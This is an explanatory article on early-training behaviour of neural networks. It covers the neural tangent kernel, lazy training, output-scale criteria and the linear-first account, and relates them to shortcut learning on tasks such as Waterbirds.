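# Near-linear behaviour early in neural network training, and what becomes of the shortcuts learned then

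## Networks, linearisation and shortcuts: the basic ideas

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. A fully trained network can compute a very complicated function, but early in training, networks often behave like much simpler models. Researchers disagree about how they are simple. One account is that the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. Another is that the predictions are close to a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Networks also tend to learn shortcuts early. Shortcuts are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. A good description of the early phase might explain why networks learn shortcuts then, and perhaps help undo them.

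### A network and its training

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) writes a network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ is the list of all the weights. The output can be a single number, such as a score that is high for one class of image and low for the other. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curved function, called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of what the units produce. Deep networks stack several such layers. The curvature is essential because, with no hidden layer and no activation function, the model is just θ · x, which is linear regression, and Halverson points out that this fails on any interesting non-linear problem.

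Before training, the computer draws the weights at random, so an untrained network is a random function. Training then reduces a loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The square loss is the easiest to analyse:

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their labels yᵢ. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a little the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. Practitioners usually compute each step from a small batch of examples, and they call one full pass through the data an epoch, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. For derivations it is simpler to use all the data at once and let the steps become infinitely small, which gives dθ/dt = −η∇L(θ).

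### The first-order expansion in the weights

Fix an input x and look at the output as a function of the weights alone. Like any smooth function, it has a straight-line approximation near a given point. If θ₀ denotes the weights at the start of training, the approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is the linearisation of the network. It amounts to a linear regression with one feature per weight, the feature being the slope ∇f(x; θ₀), and those features stay put throughout training because they depend only on the starting weights. They are in general curved functions of x.

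A toy network with one input x and two weights, f = a·b·x, shows when the linear approximation breaks down. At a = b = 1, the slope with respect to either weight is x, so the linearisation gives x(1 + Δa + Δb), where Δa and Δb are the changes in the two weights. The true output contains one more term, Δa·Δb·x. If each weight moves by 0.01, the network outputs 1.0201x and the linearisation gives 1.02x, a negligible difference. If each weight moves by 1, the figures are 4x and 3x. The accuracy of the linearisation therefore depends on how far the weights must move before the loss is low, and how sharply the function bends along the way. In a very wide network, each weight may need to move only a tiny distance because so many of them contribute.

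### The tangent kernel

The same slopes determine how the predictions change. For the square loss, gradient descent moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

and by the chain rule the output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Putting the first expression into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

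*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. For two inputs, K is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on the other. If the gradients at two images point in nearly the same direction, correcting an error on the first shifts the output on the second almost as much. If the gradients are perpendicular, the output on the second does not change.

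The equation holds for any smooth network trained with very small steps, but K depends on the current weights, so it changes as they change. In the toy network, K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. This is 2xx′ at the start and 8xx′ once both weights have reached 2, so training then corrects the same error four times as fast.

Treating K as fixed at its starting value simplifies the problem, and is equivalent to replacing the network by its linearisation. Golikov (2020) explains in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* that with a fixed kernel and square loss, the equation for the predictions becomes a linear differential equation, which has an exact solution, while the equation for the real network's weights is still non-linear. He adds that the kernels of realistic networks of finite size do change. Researchers therefore have to measure how accurate the fixed-kernel idealisation is in each case.

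### Learning one eigenvector at a time

Suppose the kernel is fixed. Collect the errors on the n training examples into one vector r, and the kernel values between all pairs of examples into an n-by-n matrix, also written K. The training equation becomes dr/dt = −ηKr. An eigenvector v of this matrix is a pattern of errors across the examples that K merely rescales, Kv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Write c for the amount of the pattern v present in the error. Then dc/dt = −ηλc, and so

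c(t) = c(0) · exp(−ηλt).

Each component of the error shrinks exponentially and independently, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Components with large eigenvalues shrink quickly, those with small ones shrink slowly, and those with an eigenvalue of zero never shrink. This difference in speed is commonly called spectral bias, the term Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*.

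The differences in speed can be very large. With a learning rate of 1 and two components with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the first is 99% learned when exp(−10t) = 0.01, at t ≈ 0.46. By then the network has learned only about 4.5% of the second, since exp(−0.046) ≈ 0.955. The second takes 100 times as long to reach 99%, at t ≈ 46.

Two training images are enough to produce such a kernel. Let K be 5.05 for each image with itself and 4.95 between the two, so that the network treats them as nearly identical. The eigenvectors correspond to the average of the two outputs, with eigenvalue 10, and the difference between them, with eigenvalue 0.1. Give the images the labels 1 and 0 and start both outputs at zero. At t = 0.46 the outputs are about 0.52 and 0.47, so their average is close to its target of 0.5, but their difference is still far from its target of 1. The outputs don't come within 0.01 of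 their labels until around t = 39.

Real training takes finite steps. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding formula, in which each step multiplies a component of the error by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the component's eigenvalue. In the example, a learning rate of 1 would multiply the top component by 1 − 10 = −9 at every step, so the error would grow; the rate has to stay below 0.2. At a rate of 0.1, the top component vanishes in one step, but the slow one takes about 460 steps to shrink by 99%. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so components with small eigenvalues are learned slowly.

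The eigenvalues can be very unequal on real data. Jacot and colleagues computed the first three for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, using a network with 10,000 units per layer, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top component is almost a constant function, so a network with this kernel would learn the overall level of the output about 42 times as fast as the first pattern that distinguishes one digit from another. The researchers also tested the exponential law by setting a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second component, then training networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The output of wider networks strayed less from a straight path to the target. Narrow networks arrived sooner than the law predicts, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the kernel growing during training.

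The order of learning depends on the model as well as the data, because the model affects the spectrum. In the MNIST experiment, increasing the factor that scales the bias terms (constants added inside each unit) made the gap between the first two components about ten times as big. Lavie and colleagues make the same point with a polynomial fit. The average square of standard Legendre polynomials over the data falls as their degree rises, so gradient descent fits the low degrees first and uses the high ones for whatever is left over. Rescaling the polynomials changes how strongly gradient descent favours the low degrees, although the data are the same.

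The fixed kernel also settles what the model predicts away from the training set. If the output starts at zero everywhere, Lee and colleagues show that at time t it is

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηKt)) y

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. Each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Stopping early leaves the components with small eigenvalues mostly out of it, and Jacot and colleagues offer this as a reason why early stopping can help, since those components are typically the noisier ones.

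### Two meanings of "linear"

So far, "linear" has meant that the output is linear in the weights. The output can also be linear in the input, and neither property implies the other.

| | Linear in the input | Not linear in the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear in the weights** | Linear regression, f = θ · x | Random-feature model: a fixed random hidden layer with a trainable output layer |
| **Not linear in the weights** | Deep network without activation functions | Ordinary deep network with activation functions |

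The random-feature model keeps the hidden layers at their random starting values and trains only the last layer. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed curved functions of the input. Lee and colleagues note that the network and its linearisation are identical for this model, so the kernel is exactly constant. Yet the model's boundary between classes can be curved from the first step of training.

A deep network without activation functions is linear in its input but not in its weights. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another, and a product of matrices is again a matrix, so the prediction is always a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Its training, however, is non-linear. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives the training equations for two weight matrices, which are coupled and have up to cubic interactions in the weights. Even in the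 toy network f = a·b·x, the gradient of the loss with respect to a contains the cubic term ab²x².

Treating linearity in the input and linearity in the weights as the same property causes a good deal of confusion. If a half-trained network gives nearly the same predictions as the best linear function of the pixels, that is evidence about the function it computes, but it doesn't show that its weights stayed near their starting point. A network without activation functions is linear in its input however far its weights move. Conversely, a network that follows its linearisation exactly may compute a strongly nonlinear function of the input. The two properties can also occur together. If the top eigenvectors of the starting kernel happen to be close to linear functions of the input, a network that follows its linearisation will at first look linear in the input as well.

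### Shortcuts, and the Waterbirds data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a small fully connected network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to sort them by position, so it scores well on new pictures made in the same way but does no better than chance when the shapes appear elsewhere. Sorting by position is consistent with the training data, since position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes. It counts as an error only because the experimenter wanted the network to use shape.

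In this example the shortcut is linear in the input. A weighted sum of pixels, with positive weights in the two corners where stars appear and negative weights in the other two, classifies every training picture correctly. Recognising a shape wherever it appears takes more than a weighted sum. This is one reason to suspect that early linearity and shortcuts are connected, though shortcuts in photographs may not be linear in the pixels.

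The shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not when the network is in use, while the core feature determines the label in both. Conflicting examples are training examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. They are the only part of the training data that penalises a network for relying on the shortcut.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images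 show a waterbird on land, and the percentages imply roughly 180 landbirds on water, so the bird and background conflict in about 240 images. The test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right, half of the test images, and none of the conflicting ones.

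This is why researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background alongside the average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way for 300 epochs. It fitted every training image, including the conflicting ones. On test images it reached 97.3% on average (weighting the four groups as in the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. They also trained a network with the same settings for a single epoch, fewer than 40 steps, and it reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score close to this. Answering "landbird" every time would give only about 77% on average, so the imbalance between the two kinds of bird does not explain the 93.8%.

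These numbers come from a network that started from weights already trained on other images. One epoch here is therefore early in adapting an existing network, and the results are weak evidence about training from random weights. Label errors can also distort the accuracy measured on the smaller groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds.

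### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about whether networks early in training are linear in their weights, in their input, in both or in neither. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearisations, while Lavie and colleagues write that networks in practice often operate far from the limit in which the kernel stays fixed. Both statements can be true if they describe different networks or different stretches of training.

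How long any linear description lasts depends on whether we measure by training time or by the fall in the loss. A phase that ends after a few dozen steps takes up a negligible share of training time, but most of the fall in the loss may happen during it, as the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 suggests.

The last question is whether a network keeps what it learns in this phase. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% after 300. The network may have partly replaced the background rule with a rule about birds, or it may have kept the background rule and memorised the 240 or so exceptions. The second possibility would explain why it still misclassifies 40% of new images in the worst group after learning to classify every training image correctly.

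## The lazy-training account: training as a linear model in the weights

The lazy-training account holds that a network can follow its linearisation throughout training. The exponential formulas for a fixed kernel then describe both the real network and the idealised one. The case for the account is mainly mathematical. Several theorems give conditions under which the linearisation is accurate, and some also bound its error.

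### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel no longer depends on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

The randomness comes from the starting weights. With one hidden layer of n units, and an output scaled by 1/√n, the kernel is an average of n contributions, one per unit, and the weights of each unit are an independent random draw. An average of many independent draws settles on a fixed value, so two very wide networks with different starting weights have nearly the same kernel. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build it up one layer at a time:

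K_{L+1}(x, x′) = K_L(x, x′) · Σ̇_{L+1}(x, x′) + Σ_{L+1}(x, x′)

Here Σ is the average, over random weights, of the product of a unit's activations at the two inputs, plus a constant for the bias terms. Σ̇ is the same average with the activation function replaced by its slope. Σ alone would be the kernel if only the last layer were trained. The product K·Σ̇ adds the contribution from training the layers below.

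For one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, s) for a weighted sum s, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give the limit explicitly. If the inputs have length 1 and the starting weights have variance 1, their formulas add up to

K(x, x′) = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π

where φ is the angle between x and x′. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. A training step on x therefore leaves the prediction at −x unchanged, because the units that are active at x are inactive at −x. For a linear function of the input, K is cos φ, and any step that raises the prediction at x lowers the prediction at −x by the same amount. So even an infinitely wide network is not restricted to linear functions of the input.

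The kernel stops changing because each of the many units has to contribute only a tiny part of the change in the output. Jacot and colleagues point out that the change in any single activation shrinks as the layers widen, but the combined effect of these changes doesn't, so the lower layers still learn. Their theorem covers training from time 0 to time T, as long as the accumulated size of the errors stays bounded over that period. With the square loss, the errors never grow, so this condition holds.

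Lee and colleagues bounded the error of the linear approximation for networks of finite width. For a network with n units in each hidden layer, trained with the square loss, they proved that with probability close to 1, the network's output differs from its linearisation's by at most a constant times 1/√n, at every moment of training and for every input of length up to 1. Making the network 100 times as wide cuts this bound to a tenth. The result requires λ_min to be positive and the learning rate to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix.

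Lee and colleagues first prove that training drives the loss to zero while the kernel stays within order 1/√n of its starting value. They then treat the real network's training equation as the linearisation's plus a small disturbance, and bound how far apart this can push the two solutions. As the network widens, the total distance the weights travel stays bounded while the number of weights grows roughly as n², so each weight moves less. The theorem holds for a fixed training set as the width grows, and the constant in front of 1/√n depends on the data, so it can't be used to confirm that a particular network is wide enough for a particular data set.

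### Output scale

Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training is caused by the scale of a model's output rather than by its width. In their analysis, almost any model with adjustable weights becomes lazy once that scale is large enough, provided its output starts near zero.

Here w denotes the weights, w₀ their starting values, h(w) the list of the model's outputs on the training inputs, and y* the list of targets. Dh is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²h contains the second derivatives, which measure how fast those slopes change as the weights move. Double bars around a quantity denote its size.

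Now take one small gradient step with learning rate η on the loss F. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖²/F. The weights move a distance η‖∇F‖, so the slopes change by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖ · ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the slopes hardly change. That requires

‖∇F‖/F ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖.

For the square loss, F = ½‖h(w₀) − y*‖², and ‖∇F‖ is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h(w₀) − y*‖. Putting these in and dropping a factor of 2 gives the criterion

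κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

κ is larger when the model's outputs start further from the targets or when the curvature is stronger. Steeper slopes make κ smaller, both because the weights don't have to move as far and because a given change in the slopes is proportionally smaller.

Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both the slopes and the second derivatives by α. Because the slopes enter as a square, κ becomes

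κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If the output starts at zero, ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ is the size of the targets, and κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Otherwise, the starting error grows with α and κ levels off. Experimenters therefore make the output start at zero, either by subtracting the initial output from the model or by starting the hidden units in pairs whose outputs cancel. Larger starting weights also favour lazy training, because in a network with q layers of ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying every starting weight by λ is equivalent to multiplying α by λ^q.

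Chizat and colleagues note that a small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. For example, let f = u + 100v², with both weights starting at 0 and a target of 1. The initial slopes are 1 for u and 0 for v, and the second derivative with respect to v is 200, so κ = 200. Because the slope for v is 0 at v = 0, gradient descent never moves v. The model curves only in v, so it follows its linearisation exactly throughout training.

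### A model with two weights

The model f = α(uv − 1), with u = v = 1 at the start, a target of 1 and the square loss, is simple enough to solve completely. Since h = uv − 1 starts at zero, the initial distance to the target is 1. The slopes of h in u and v are both 1 at the start, so ‖Dh‖² = 2. The only curvature is the cross term between u and v, which gives ‖D²h‖ = 1. Hence κ = 1/(2α).

The model is symmetric in the two weights, so they stay equal during training, and f = α(u² − 1). The kernel is α²(u² + v²) = 2α²u². Since u² = 1 + f/α, the kernel is 1 + f/α times its starting value. When training ends at f = 1, it has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/α.

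The same formula gives the distance the weights travel, since each ends at √(1 + 1/α). In the linearisation, f = α(Δu + Δv), so each weight must move by 1/(2α), which equals κ in this model.

For the timing, Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α², so that a large α doesn't simply speed up training. The output then obeys df/dt = 2(1 + f/α)(1 − f), while the linearisation obeys df/dt = 2(1 − f). Solving both equations gives these figures:

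| | α = 10 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.05 | 5 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.049 | 2.32 |
| Movement of each weight in the linearisation | 0.05 | 5 |
| Final kernel divided by starting kernel | 1.1 | 11 |
| Largest gap between the two outputs during training | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| Time to reach an output of 0.99 | 2.14 | 0.32 |
| Time to reach an output of 0.99 in the linearisation | 2.30 | 2.30 |

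The linearisation describes the whole of training well at α = 10 but not at α = 0.1, where the kernel grows elevenfold and the model reaches its target about seven times as fast as the linearisation does. The model and the linearisation both end with an output of 1 on the training example, so comparing only their final outputs there would not reveal the difference.

### How the error grows with training time

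Chizat and colleagues prove several bounds on the gap between a model and its linearisation. The most general, Theorem 2.2, assumes that the output starts at zero and covers training from time 0 to a fixed time T. Over that period, the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The model's weights differ from the linearisation's by order 1/α², and the outputs differ by order 1/α. The loss need not be convex. However, the constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with T, because a gap in the outputs changes the gradient, which can then widen the gap.

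With the square loss, a gap in the outputs doesn't feed on itself in this way, since both versions are heading for the same targets. Theorem 2.3 makes use of this. Let k be the number of gradient steps, each of the largest size that keeps training stable. Then

gap / initial error ≤ (k²/α) · [Lip(Dh) / Lip(h)²] · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖

where Lip(h) and Lip(Dh) bound the slopes and the curvature in a ball of radius r around the starting weights. The scale α must be at least k‖αh(w₀) − y*‖/(r · Lip(h)), which ensures that the weights are still inside the ball after k steps. Apart from k², the right-hand side is κ again, with bounds over the ball in place of the values at the starting point. The square arises because the weights drift in proportion to k/α, the kernel changes in proportion to that drift, and the outputs accumulate the effect over k steps.

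The two-weight model shows how tight this bound is when r is as small as the condition allows. At α = 0.1 and time 0.01, the bound is 0.0025 and the actual gap is 0.0021. By time 0.1 the output has reached only 0.42, but from then on no radius satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no bound. At α = 10 the bound is looser. It is 0.14 when the actual gap peaks at 0.016, and by time 2 it has risen to 1.25, too large to be useful, while the actual gap has shrunk to 0.005.

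Theorem 2.4 removes the dependence on time. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as the square loss does. It also assumes that the model has enough freedom around w₀ to fit any set of targets. If α is large enough, the error then shrinks exponentially to zero, and the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by order 1/α at all times. In the two-weight model, "large enough" means α > 16, so the theorem doesn't cover α = 10, although training is clearly lazy at that value.

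A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck, yet large networks routinely reach zero training loss. One of the main attractions of the lazy-training account is that this theorem proves they must do so in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues also show that a lazy network makes nearly the same predictions as its linearisation on test data as well as on the training set.

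### Why wide networks tend to be lazy

If output scale is the cause, it should explain the infinite-width theorems, and it does. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units whose combined output is multiplied by a factor s. The squared size of the slopes is a sum over units, of order m·s². The curvature doesn't add up in the same way. The weights of different units never multiply each other, so ‖D²h‖ is set by the most curved single unit and is only of order s. The ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² is therefore of order 1/(m·s). The starting output is a sum of m random terms that largely cancel, and has size √m·s. Multiplying the ratio by the distance to the targets, Chizat and colleagues find that the average value of κ is at most of order

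1/√m + 1/(m·s).

With s = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. Jacot and colleagues used this scaling. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width, so the bound does not imply lazy training. Networks with this scaling instead approach the mean-field limit, in which the hidden units still move during training.

We can check this by widening the two-weight model to m copies, each starting at u = v = 1, and letting f be s times the sum of (uv − 1) over the copies. The copies all move together, so f = m·s·(u² − 1), which is the original model with α = m·s. If s = 1/√m, then 100 copies behave exactly like the original model with α = 10. With 10,000 copies, α = 100, so each weight moves by 0.005 and the kernel grows by 1%. If s = 1/m, then α = 1 for any number of copies, so each weight always moves by 0.41 and the kernel doubles.

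This doesn't contradict the infinite-width theorems, because standard starting weights imply the 1/√m scaling. Chizat and colleagues add that in very wide networks with more than two layers, this scaling is essentially unavoidable if the starting weights are independent and have mean zero, since the first gradients would otherwise explode or vanish. They accept that such networks become lazy as their layers widen without limit, but they dispute that the networks which perform well are anywhere near that limit. In their experiments, standard image networks became less accurate as α increased.

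### Early closeness and laziness

Every smooth model is close to its linearisation at the very start of training. Chizat and colleagues use "lazy" only for the less expected case in which the model stays close to its linearisation until training stops.

The two-weight model at α = 0.1 is close to its linearisation early on, but it is not lazy. At time 0.01 its output is 0.0219, and the linearisation gives 0.0198. By then the kernel has already grown by 22%, and it eventually grows elevenfold. It has doubled by the time the output reaches 0.1, when the loss is still 81% of its starting value, so most of the learning happens after the linearisation has failed.

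Every account predicts that a real network stays near its linearisation for the first few steps, so observing this is not evidence for the lazy-training account. The agreement supports that account only if it lasts until training ends. A weaker claim about the early phase could still be interesting, but it would have to include how much the loss falls while the agreement lasts.

If a network is lazy, the account predicts that its early phase is not distinct from the rest of training, because the same linear model describes all of it. The kernel at initialisation fixes the order in which the network learns, so a researcher could compute that order before the first step. With the square loss and a fixed kernel, no component of the error grows back, so the network does not unlearn anything it learned early.

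Even if a network isn't lazy, the theorems give tighter bounds for whatever it learns fastest. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the top component needed one step and the slow one about 460, so the factor k² in Theorem 2.3 is 1 for the top component and over 200,000 for the slow one. A network with a moderate κ could learn its dominant patterns almost exactly as its linearisation does, then depart from it while learning the rest. This is probably the most that the account can guarantee for ordinary networks. However, the theorem gives only an upper bound, and the example with α = 10 shows that the actual gap can be far smaller.

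The theorems hold for any kernel, and they don't establish which patterns have the large eigenvalues, whether those patterns are close to linear functions of the input, or whether they correspond to shortcuts. They also don't establish how large κ is in the networks that people actually train.

### Cross-entropy loss

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, to which the strongest of these theorems don't apply. With two classes, labelled 1 and 0, this loss converts the output f into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for class 1, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. For an example with label 1, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(−f)). It keeps falling as f grows but never reaches zero, so training pushes the output towards infinity. The loss also flattens out as f grows, so it isn't strongly convex and Theorem 2.4 doesn't apply.

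In the two-weight model with label 1, the kernel is still 1 + f/α times its starting value, but now f has no upper limit. At α = 10, the kernel has grown by 46% when the probability of the correct label reaches 0.99, and by 92% when it reaches 0.9999. A larger α delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. The growth is slow, though, because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Reaching 0.9999 takes about 70 times as long as reaching 0.99.

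Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove a general version of this for fully connected networks and for residual networks, which have extra connections that skip over layers. At any finite width, the kernel on the training examples moves away from its infinite-width limit as training time goes to infinity, and the eventual distance doesn't shrink to zero as the network widens. They assume that the kernel stays near its limit and derive a contradiction, since its smallest eigenvalue would then stay above some positive number and the weights would diverge.

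Yu and colleagues' conclusion that tangent-kernel theory isn't applicable to classification is too strong for the early phase of training. Their theorem fixes the width and lets the time go to infinity, whereas a claim about early training fixes the time and lets the width or the output scale grow. The earlier results still hold when the time is fixed. Under the cross-entropy loss, the error on each example is at most 1, so the errors accumulated up to time T stay bounded, as the theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires. Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues doesn't require convexity, so it also covers cross-entropy over a fixed training time. Lee and colleagues observed that the gap between the network and its linear approximation under cross-entropy could become much worse late in training, once the outputs were growing steadily.

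Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) show in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that either of two changes to the training objective can keep the kernel nearly fixed, however long training lasts. One adds a penalty, ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the weights away from their starting values. The other, label smoothing, replaces labels of exactly 0 and 1 with probabilities strictly between them. In both cases the outputs that minimise the objective are finite, so training does not keep pushing the weights further from their starting values. The gap between the network and its linearisation is then at most of order (log n)^c/√n throughout training, where n is the width and c depends only on the architecture. This is nearly the rate that Lee and colleagues found for the square loss.

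The result depends on whether the softmax, the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities, counts as part of the network or part of the loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed in 2020 that the kernel changes during training if the softmax is the network's last layer. Plenk and colleagues count it as part of the loss. The kernel of the raw outputs then stays nearly fixed, and applying the softmax to the linearisation gives probabilities close to the network's.

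They tested the theory on a four-layer network that sorts MNIST digits into odd and even, tracking the kernel's value at three images. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing alone, it converged, but to a value noticeably different from its initial one. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was fairly narrow. The two-weight model behaves similarly under label smoothing. For a target probability of 0.95, the output stops at ln 19 ≈ 2.9, and at α = 10 the kernel ends up 29% larger than it started. Smoothing keeps the kernel's change finite, but the change is small only if the width or output scale is large.

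Three images and one easy task are a weak test, though the theorem doesn't depend on them. Its conditions are a more serious limit on how far it applies in practice. It doesn't cover weight decay, the usual penalty on the weights, because weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards their starting values. A classifier trained on ordinary labels without a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values will leave the lazy regime if training goes on long enough. A wider network or a larger output scale can only delay this.

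## The linear-first account: networks begin by learning a linear function of the input

The theorems about lazy training hold for any kernel, so they don't determine what a network learns first. The linear-first account holds that it first learns something close to the best linear function of the input. This account doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values, although the main theorem supporting it relies on them staying there for a limited time.

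### Measuring how much a linear classifier explains

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports that a linear classifier can account for almost all of a network's improvement in the first epochs of training. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which trains the network on small batches of data.

Counting how often the network and a linear classifier agree would not establish this. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of two-class examples, however different their rules are. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore used mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. I(F; Y) is the information that F gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information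 that F still gives once L is known. They define the performance correlation as

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

If the network's prediction adds nothing to the linear classifier's, the last term is zero and μ equals I(F; Y). The ratio μ / I(F; Y) is the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

For example, suppose the network and the linear classifier are each right 75% of the time on two equally common classes, with errors split evenly between the classes. Each classifier's prediction then carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. If the two classifiers always agree, the ratio is 1. If they make their errors independently, they agree on 62.5% of the examples and the ratio is 0.24. If the network is right on every example that the linear classifier gets wrong, the ratio is −0.65. A NeurIPS reviewer of *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing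 Complexity* (2019) doubted that the measure could detect this last case, but withdrew the objection after reading the authors' reply.

The measure ignores anything in the network's behaviour that doesn't help to predict the label. A network that copied the linear classifier but flipped a random tenth of its answers would still have a ratio of 1, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out in their conference slides. A high ratio therefore means that the network has learned little of use beyond the linear classifier, though it may still compute a nonlinear function.

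### Four classification tasks

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks. One was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Two used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one of these, the networks had to tell animals from objects, and in the other, the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The fourth used random inputs x with 100 coordinates, labelled sign(w · x + sin(w′ · x)), where w and w′ are perpendicular, so the label has a linear part and a wavy part.

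For the images they used a network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. For the synthetic task they used a fully connected network with two layers of 256 units. They trained all the networks from random weights on the cross-entropy loss. They kept the learning rates small, at 0.001 for the image networks and 0.01 for the synthetic task, to see the early phase in more detail.

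They define this phase as ending at step T₀, when the network first performs as well as the linear classifier. The table, from the paper's appendix, gives the shares at that step. For comparison, it includes a random classifier, which is as accurate as the linear one but makes its errors at random.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
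|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, linear plus sine | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives the figures 0.80 and 0.31 for the first five classes against the last five, but the appendix gives them for animals against objects. The appendix is probably right, because a value of 0.31 isn't plausible at 58% accuracy. If errors are independent, a random classifier explains about 0.03 of the performance when both classifiers are 58% accurate, 0.24 at 75% and 0.52 at 87%.

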